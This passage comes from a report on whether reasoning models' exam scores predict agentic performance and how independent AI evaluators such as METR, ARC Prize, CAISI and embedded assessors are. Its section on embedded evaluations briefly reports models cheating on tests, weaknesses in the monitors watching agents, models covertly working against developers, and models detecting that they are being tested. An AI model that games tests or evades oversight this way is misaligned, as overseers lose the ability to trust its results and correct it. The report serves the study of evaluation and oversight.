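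Overthinking could be a result of failure rather than its cause, since an agent may plan in circles because it is stuck on a hard problem. One experiment partly addresses this objection by comparing attempts at the same task. A single run of o1 at low effort solved 21.0% of the tasks. Making two low-effort runs and keeping the one with the lower overthinking score raised the figure to 27.3%. The two runs cost $800, against $1,400 for a high-effort run that solved 29.1%. The scores therefore helped to pick out good attempts, whether or not overthinking had caused the bad ones to fail.

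DeepSeek's R1 overthought no more than its base model, V3. Two models of the same size from Alibaba's Qwen family, one trained to reason and one not, both scored about 2.3. The averages are therefore not enough to conclude that training a model to reason makes it overthink. o1 overthought slightly less at high effort than at low effort (2.43 against 2.77), and the largest change came from native function calling, which cut its score from 2.43 to 1.05. Overthinking, as the study uses the term, is therefore different from thinking a lot. In o1's case, it looks more like the result of a poor fit between the model and the agent loop around it.

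### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In mid-2025, researchers at Apple started another argument about whether reasoning models fail because of their thinking or because of the means they have to act. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and R1 with V3. They took 25 answers per puzzle and checked every move with a simulator.

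The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. The accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on hard puzzles. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to use fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty left. Even when given a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at nearly the same difficulty.

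Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the hard Tower of Hanoi puzzles required longer answers than the models could output. Some of the models' answers stated this, but the automatic grader counted them as failures of reasoning. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculated that at about eight tokens per move, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take about 65,500 tokens, which exceeds a typical limit of 64,000 even before counting the model's reasoning. Even with unlimited space, a model that gets 99.99% of moves right would have only a 44% chance of completing all 8,191 without an error.

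However, output limits cannot explain every failure. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini without tools failed the puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three, even though the solution is short. In some attempts, its answer was that the puzzle was impossible.

Khan and colleagues attribute such failures to an "agentic gap", meaning that the models can reason but have no way to carry out and test their plans. When they let o4-mini and GPT-4o (which is not a reasoning model) run Python code, both wrote search programs that solved the puzzles with up to five pairs. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, the search was too large. GPT-4o wrote a plausible plan, ran it and presented a solution that broke the rules. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but the model simulated it, found that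 it failed and switched to a method that worked.

We would expect this result if reasoning ability carried over to acting, because both models had the same tool and only the reasoning model used it to catch its own mistake. But it is a single case, and the two models differ in more than their reasoning training. The reply also tests a different ability, since a model that writes a program to solve the puzzle has not shown that it can reliably carry out thousands of moves by itself. An agent can usually leave such work to code, so Apple's result is a weak objection to most agentic claims. It is more relevant to long jobs that no simple program can do because every step needs judgement, such as answering a thousand different customer complaints.

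### More thinking in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The largest test of whether extra thinking makes agents better is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led from Princeton University. Before HAL, only two of its nine benchmarks had results for at least four of the chosen models in the same harness. Kapoor and colleagues built software that can run many different agents on all nine, spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, and record every model call with its cost. They made 21,730 runs for about $40,000.

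| Area | Benchmarks | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Web use | Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench, GAIA | Apply filters on a shopping site, or answer a question that takes several searches |
| Science | CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench, SciCode | Reproduce the results of a published paper |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified Mini, USACO | Repair a real fault, or solve a competition problem |
| Customer service | TAU-bench Airline | Handle a passenger's request using the airline's database |

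The nine models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, where the team estimated that running Opus would cost about $20,000.

To isolate the effect of thinking, the team ran the three Claude models with thinking off and with thinking set to high, and o4-mini at low and high effort. Each comparison used the same benchmark and harness. More thinking gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

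The paper's abstract describes this as "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and Albayaydh and colleagues repeat the claim. It is too strong, because the 21 cases include ties. Chance could also explain the split. If each comparison were a coin toss, 21 or more of the 36 would show no gain about one time in five. HAL therefore gives good evidence that more thinking did not reliably help these agents, but little evidence that it generally hurt them.

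This result is hard to apply to the models of late 2026. For the Claude models, "high" meant 4,096 thinking tokens, the default in the software that connected them to HAL. Moonshot allowed Kimi K2 Thinking almost twelve times as many for each step in its test on Humanity's Last Exam. The newest model in the effort comparisons, Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025. HAL's results can't show what happens when a developer trains a model to think between actions over hundreds of steps and gives it enough thinking tokens to do so.

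The result does rule out a general law that more thinking makes any agent better. Albayaydh and colleagues also describe a February 2026 study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts per task reliably improved the results. Its explanation was a "context ceiling", beyond which more thinking stops helping because the model's working memory is full, and a "verification gap", meaning that agents could not tell which of their attempts had succeeded.

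### What has changed in newer models

Developers now train reasoning models to use tools instead of relying on reasoning ability to carry over to agentic tasks. If such a model does well on these tasks, its training in tool use may contribute as much as its reasoning ability.

Qin and colleagues saw something similar at an earlier stage of training. They tested successive versions of one of their own base models on SWE-bench Verified, and its success rate rose from 10% to 27% over the stage in which they first added records resembling agent logs to the training data. In that stage they also lengthened the text the model could handle from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the logs may not explain the whole increase. But both changes have much more to do with acting over many steps than with solving exam questions.

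Newer models also tend to be more planful, and more planful models tend to succeed more often, according to *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 345,667 logs and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models in 50 harnesses. They used another language model to label what the agent was doing at each step, then statistically removed the effects of the task and the harness. Planfulness was one of the six traits that remained. GPT-5.1 was the least planful model, even though it is newer than many of the others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agentic training may have made newer models more planful, but they cannot separate its effect from other differences between old and new models with their data.

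The most informative experiment would run a leading 2026 model with thinking on and off across a wide range of agentic tasks, keeping the harness, tools and budget the same. No one seems to have published such a comparison. ARC Prize reports ARC-AGI-3 scores at different levels of reasoning effort, but these cover only one kind of task.

### Predicting agentic scores from cheaper tests

Even if extra thinking does not always help a given model, exam scores could still predict which models make better agents. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting a model's score on an agentic benchmark from its answers to 100 short questions, at about a hundredth of the cost of a full agentic test.

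PACE draws its questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks with almost 60,000 items in total. It picks some items because a set of known models score in roughly the same order on them as on the agentic benchmark. Others must also capture much of the overall variation between the models. A regression then assigns each item a weight, and the predicted agentic score is the weighted sum of the new model's results. To test the method, the team left out one of fourteen models at a time, chose the items and weights using the other thirteen, and predicted the missing model's score.

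PACE's predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Their rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation), and they identified the better agent in a pair of models 84% of the time. The rankings were least accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where the correlation was 0.67, even though the average error was only 2.1 points. This suggests that the models' scores were close together, in which case even a crude guess would have had a small error.

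Of the 100 items PACE uses to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 65 test visual understanding, many of them with picture puzzles, even though the benchmark's code repair tasks involve no images. Song and colleagues explain that these items separated the strongest models best, whereas most of the models could already handle the planning and coding questions. The items work because models that are good at one task are usually good at the other. This correlation does not show that solving picture puzzles helps an agent repair software, because it can hold even if neither ability depends on the other.

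### One general factor or several

Factor analysis looks for the smallest number of underlying abilities that could account for a table of scores. In the case that matters here, the score of model *i* on benchmark *j* is

*x*<sub>ij</sub> = λ<sub>j</sub>*g*<sub>i</sub> + μ<sub>j</sub>*a*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>,

where *g*<sub>i</sub> is the model's general ability, *a*<sub>i</sub> is a separate agentic ability, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is everything else. The weights λ<sub>j</sub> and μ<sub>j</sub> express how much benchmark *j* draws on each ability. If acting is a distinct ability, μ<sub>j</sub> should be large for agentic benchmarks and near zero for exams. If one ability is enough, the second term drops out.

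A single general ability explains much of the variation in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) made a separate agentic factor easier to detect by including, among twelve benchmarks, four that imitate paid work or tasks with several steps, such as work in a computer terminal and customer service at a bank. He fixed his criteria in advance, applied them to the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and found that the four did not form a factor of their own.

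Zhu then tested whether several factors could predict a held-out benchmark better than one general factor. Several factors did slightly better, but one factor did better when he used a different family of prediction methods. Using several factors also improved predictions of the exam-style benchmarks. The data therefore reflect more than one ability, but those abilities do not divide neatly into exam-taking and agentic work.

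Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* comes closer to finding an agentic dimension. It uses principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component covered about half the variation and had positive weights for every major benchmark. The second, which was only borderline significant, had high weights for office tasks, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights for video understanding and very hard mathematics. Five Claude models scored highest on the second component, and GPT-5 and o4-mini were among the five lowest.

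Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. The "deep" explanation is that a single ability drives performance on everything, so a developer that improves it also gets better agents. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. The second component slightly favours the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The premise that reasoning carries over to acting depends on something closer to the deep explanation.

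### How scores can correlate when transfer fails

The correlations also look stronger than they are because models improve over time. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories. It warns that the correlation depends heavily on the range of the models' release dates. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so including both raises the correlation between benchmarks. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the general factor.

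A correlation can be very misleading. Suppose a company releases four models over several years and tests each at low and high reasoning effort.

| Model | Exam score, low → high effort | Agentic score, low → high effort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 → 25 | 10 → 8 |
| B | 40 → 45 | 25 → 23 |
| C | 60 → 65 | 40 → 38 |
| D | 80 → 85 | 55 → 53 |

Across all eight pairs of scores, the ordinary correlation between exam and agentic performance is 0.99 and the rank correlation is 0.90. But with more thinking, each of these models does better on exams and worse as an agent. The correlation comes from differences between models, which the company may have produced by training each new model in both skills. It therefore can't be used to predict what happens when only the reasoning improves.

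HAL's results show a milder version of this pattern. On six of the nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, but raising the same model's reasoning effort brought no gain in most comparisons. A buyer choosing between two ordinary models can therefore reasonably expect the one with better exam scores to be the better agent, but those scores are a poor guide to whether a higher effort setting is worth paying for.

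They are also a poor guide to models with unusual training. Song and colleagues warn that PACE may fail for a new model that differs substantially from the fourteen it learned from. All fourteen could run as agents, so PACE's accuracy on them is little evidence of how accurate it would be for V3.2-Speciale, an Olympiad medal-winning model that DeepSeek released without tool use.

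## What makes an evaluation independent

Scores from agentic benchmarks spare readers from inferring anything from exams, but readers do have to trust the developer's own measurement. An independent evaluation is the obvious check. The word "independent" leaves a lot open, though, because the developer may still have paid for the benchmark, supplied a special version of the model or vetted the report. It helps to ask six questions separately:

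- Who writes the tasks? The author decides which skills count, and knows the answers.
- Who runs the model? The tester picks the harness and the budget, and decides which attempts to throw out.
- Who pays? An evaluator that lives on a developer's money has a reason to keep the developer happy.
- What access does the evaluator get? A public account shows much less than the training data does.
- Who may block or edit the report?
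- Who chooses which models to test? Every published score can be correct while the unflattering ones never appear.

Real evaluators tend to do well on some of these and badly on others.

### METR's agreement with OpenAI

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR used its own tasks and ran the model itself. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), access to the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and answers to a questionnaire.

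In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its summary. METR says both sides understood informally that the review was for confidential information, and that the review did not change the summary's conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

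Despite OpenAI's veto, METR was free to publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. Such terms make it much easier for OpenAI to block a judgement based on its internal incidents than a success rate on METR's own tasks, which METR could measure again once the model was on sale.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Other donations provide most of its funding, and according to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers, which are worth money, as the cost of the HAL runs suggests.

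### ARC Prize and its sponsors

ARC Prize takes money from the companies it tests. Five AI laboratories became sponsors when it launched its programme for verifying scores. It earmarked the new funds for ARC-AGI-3, including more and better games, so the laboratories helped pay for a benchmark that would test their own models.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets out the safeguards. Sponsors get no special access to hidden tasks and no say over what ARC Prize tests, how it tests, or when it publishes. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a laboratory, including previous or pending employment there, take no part in deciding whether to test it or publish its results. If ARC Prize tests a model before release, it must publish the results within 30 days of release, so a sponsor can't suppress a bad score. A panel of academics reviews the policy but not the individual results.

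The policy is less reassuring about which models get tested. ARC Prize selects them at its discretion, and a commercial provider normally needs revenue of more than $10 million a month to qualify. ARC Prize reasons that a company with many customers is under pressure to build models that do more than pass one benchmark. The rule also keeps small developers off the main leaderboard, however capable their models are. No run may cost more than $10,000, and each score comes from a single run, so readers can't tell from it how much the result would vary if the test were repeated.

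Donations aside, ARC Prize also depends on the companies to keep its semi-private tasks confidential, because it has to send those tasks to a developer's servers to test a commercial model. It requires providers to agree not to retain any data, but acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

### A commissioned benchmark and a government tester

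OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from Epoch AI and received most of the problems with their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced o3's score on the benchmark. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI withheld some of the solutions as a check.

Epoch AI is an outside tester, but when it runs FrontierMath, it uses questions that OpenAI has seen and its competitors have not. The late disclosure made this worse because readers of the first results could not take OpenAI's access into account. None of this shows that OpenAI misused the material.

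The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, assesses foreign competitors such as DeepSeek and does not need developers' money. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so CAISI can run the models on its own machines without permission, and DeepSeek has no say over the report. In funding and editorial control, this is about as independent as testing gets. However, the US government wants American companies to win, and CAISI chooses which foreign models to examine and which American models to compare them with, so that choice deserves more scrutiny than the calculations.

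### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers let evaluators into their offices. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, had set out terms for such work in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose what access it had.

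On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees got company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

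Redactions can still remove much of the evidence. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which gives readers more reason to want to see it.

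The earlier exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went better in this respect. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR stated that, except where noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three others: Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

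| Assessor | Subject of the pilot |
|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the systems that monitor for it |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training |

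Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff involved, who get six weeks of access to a handful of models, the models' raw reasoning and many logs. They can request more, and will publicly report any requests OpenAI refuses. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

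Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under an unusual clause, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

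This falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, as Transluce says outright. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that assessors could talk freely only to pre-approved employees and could not read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

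Unlike the others, Goodfire produces its findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but it is probably best treated as a supplier.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is sensible for a security hole, but if a developer applied the same rule to a disappointing benchmark result, it could launch the model before the result came out.

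### What deeper access is good for

The OpenAI pilots examine whether models misbehave and whether anyone would notice, so they do not check the scores in launch posts. But the same kind of access could answer questions about agentic ability that outsiders can only guess at. When METR wondered whether Claude Opus 4.6 had seen its public tasks in training, it had to rely on Anthropic's word and some simple checks, whereas an evaluator with access to the training data could search it for the tasks.

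Access also helps an evaluator test the same model and settings as the developer. A public interface may lack the setting that produced the developer's score, and the model behind it can change after launch. Even ARC Prize, a well-funded outside evaluator, sometimes cannot complete a test at high reasoning effort because the provider's interface keeps timing out. An unsuitable interface probably also caused most of the gap between Cuadron's first score for o1 and OpenAI's.

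Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a broader case against testing only the finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour hard to interpret.

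OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the best out of its models and asks them to include at least one baseline run in Codex. Evaluators who ignore this advice may underrate the model, but following it lets OpenAI design part of the test. ARC Prize addresses this by publishing separate scores for the two kinds of harness, which seems better than publishing either score alone.

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Someone who pays for an ordinary account is an excellent tester of whether customers will get roughly the advertised performance, because customers will be in the same position. But outside runs can't prove that the model never trained on the benchmark, no matter how many there are.

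### The charge of capture

Some critics think that the evaluators are too close to the industry for any of these terms to matter. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

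Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum share the same philanthropic funders, and that people move between these organisations and AI companies. For example, the head of one member organisation, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman finds that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs and pending offers. The standard also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it can't prevent an evaluator from being lenient with a developer in the hope of being invited back.

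METR's rules on donations address the crudest version of the charge, that the companies buy its conclusions. They don't address the concern about future access, which no funding policy can fix. Disclosure helps a little, and the Forum's letter, Transluce and Apollo all rely on it heavily. ARC Prize's policy already covers previous and pending employment, so at least one of the gaps Bak-Coleman identifies is easy to close.

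METR largely agrees with its critics about its authority. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR has not intended to claim that it audits anything or provides meaningful oversight. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own views in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because no settled methods exist for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and companies rarely make claims about that risk that anybody could cleanly verify. It was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who named METR as an example of an evaluator that could verify a company's commitments.

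METR has published findings that are unfavorable to AI developers. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents. These findings are only modest evidence of independence, because outsiders cannot see what an evaluator chose to leave out.

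Benchmark scores are less vulnerable to capture than judgements about risk, because a second evaluator can run the same test and show that a score was inflated. To do so, the second evaluator needs access to the tasks. METR keeps most of its suite private so that developers can't train models on it, but this also prevents other evaluators from fully checking METR's results.

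## How developers' scores compare with independent ones

An independent evaluator may get a worse result than the developer in three situations. The same model may score lower on the same test. The evaluator may have tested a different version of the model. Or both may have measured correctly, but the developer published results from the tests on which its model did best. Only the first situation casts doubt on the published score.

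### The same test run again

The most systematic comparison uses GPQA Diamond, an exam of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts get right and most non-experts get wrong. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published score with its own.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
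| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral had published no score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company endorsed.

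To judge whether the difference between a developer's score and its own could be chance, Epoch AI divided the difference by the standard error of its own score, which was between 2 and 3.2 points. The result had to exceed about 2 to be significant, so the test can only detect an exaggeration of roughly four to six points or more. No result exceeded 1. Six of the seven developers that published scores reported a higher number than Epoch AI measured, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. That average could easily be chance too, and a buyer would hardly notice an exaggeration of one point.

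Exam scores still depend on the settings. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without Z.ai's recommended prompt. With that prompt and Z.ai's other settings, CAISI reproduced the developer's results on GPQA Diamond and on a mathematics exam.

No one seems to have published an equivalent comparison for agentic benchmarks, but in three pairs of scores for SWE-bench Verified, the independent score is lower by about two to eight points. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives 68% for GPT-5.1 in Epoch AI's test, against the 76.3% OpenAI reported. CAISI (2026) measured 79% for Claude Opus 4.6, for which There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a developer-reported 80.8%. CAISI also measured 89.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, while the benchmark tracker Steel.dev lists 93.9% for Claude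 Mythos. The 80.8% and 93.9% figures are second-hand.

CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, harness and token budgets. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, performance improved significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits and reran key models. So part of any earlier gap was due to Epoch AI's set-up.

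Evaluators do not always run the same tasks either. The Decoder reported that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems for o3 and o4-mini because of technical trouble. If a model solves 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%. In practice the effect may be much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems and calculates that this would change one published score for GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%.

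Anthropic found that its own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, did not match those on the benchmark's official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of errors in the computing infrastructure, most of them unrelated to the model. Anthropic traced the discrepancy to how strictly its system enforced each task's limits on computing resources.

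Outside evaluators of agents often don't try to repeat the developer's run. For example, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tests every model on this harder coding benchmark in one uniform harness, instead of using each developer's own. This makes sense for ranking models, but if the score differs from the developer's, evaluators can't tell whether the developer's score was obtainable under the developer's conditions. For most agentic scores, therefore, nobody has tested whether others can obtain them.

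### The same name, a different model

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of a score that came from a different version than the one released. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version, o3-preview, on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles that requires no tools. The model scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% without that limit. Four months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the newly released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, the model gave no answer on seven of the hundred tasks, which counted as wrong, but getting all seven right would have raised its score only to 60%.

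OpenAI confirmed that the o3 model available to customers in April was different from the preview that ARC Prize scored in December. The released model could also process images, had less computing power available for each answer, and had gone through further training for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model on it directly. ARC Prize's December scores were correct for the preview but did not apply to the released model.

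OpenAI also announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI’s o3* (2025). On 18 April 2025, two days after o3's release, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December figures included a lower bound that matched Epoch AI's result. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290.

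The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A model that scores 25% on 180 problems has solved 45 of them. If the larger set included all 180, solving only those 45 would still give a score of 15.5%. The rest of the gap would have to come from differences in the model, its harness or its computing power, and ARC Prize's results make it likely that the change of model contributed.

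Neither benchmark is agentic, but version names cause the same problem on agentic tests. CAISI measured 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified in April 2026. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows 96.4% on 1 September for "DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813", presumably a revision from 13 August. A reader who missed the "0813" might think one of the evaluators had made a serious mistake. The harnesses also differed, so the 22-point gap does not measure how much DeepSeek improved the model.

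Independent evaluators sometimes test versions that customers can't get. For its capability tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used American models with their system-level safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. This is a sensible way to measure maximum hacking ability, but a customer who gave the public version the same task might get a refusal. For GLM-5.2 itself, CAISI tested a compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users.

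### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, shows the third kind of gap most clearly. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks. The scores are percentages.

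| Benchmark | Content | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in open-source software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a tool in another programming language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research problems in science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
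| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost two points higher than Opus 4.6 on average across the five science and mathematics exams, but five points lower on SWE-bench Verified. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

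CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check that it had configured the model properly, it first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. It had also committed to its benchmark suite in advance, so it could not pick tests after seeing the results.

Three of the nine benchmarks are agentic: the hacking challenges, PortBench and SWE-bench Verified. For these, CAISI used a simple general-purpose agent from Inspect, an open-source testing framework. The agent could use up to a million "weighted tokens" per task, or half a million on SWE-bench Verified. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each distinct token it reads counts as 0.23, and every input token, including repeats, counts as another 0.02. For example, an agent might write 200,000 tokens, read 300,000 distinct ones, and receive 10 million input tokens in total because the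 harness resends the record at every step. It would use 200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 469,000 weighted tokens, just under the SWE-bench Verified limit.

A developer can mislead readers by choosing which benchmark results to publish, even if every score is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the difference between their scores varies from benchmark to benchmark with a standard deviation of three points. If one developer runs twenty benchmarks and publishes the eight on which its model compares best, its table will show an average lead of almost three points.

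It is less clear that DeepSeek did this. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks came from a set that ARC Prize does not publish, so DeepSeek could hardly have included either in its launch table. DeepSeek may simply have reported results on commonly used tests. The model could do better on those because DeepSeek tuned its training to such tasks, because some of the tasks leaked into the training data, or because the model is better at answering exam questions than at carrying out tasks. CAISI's comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

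### How CAISI turns scores into months

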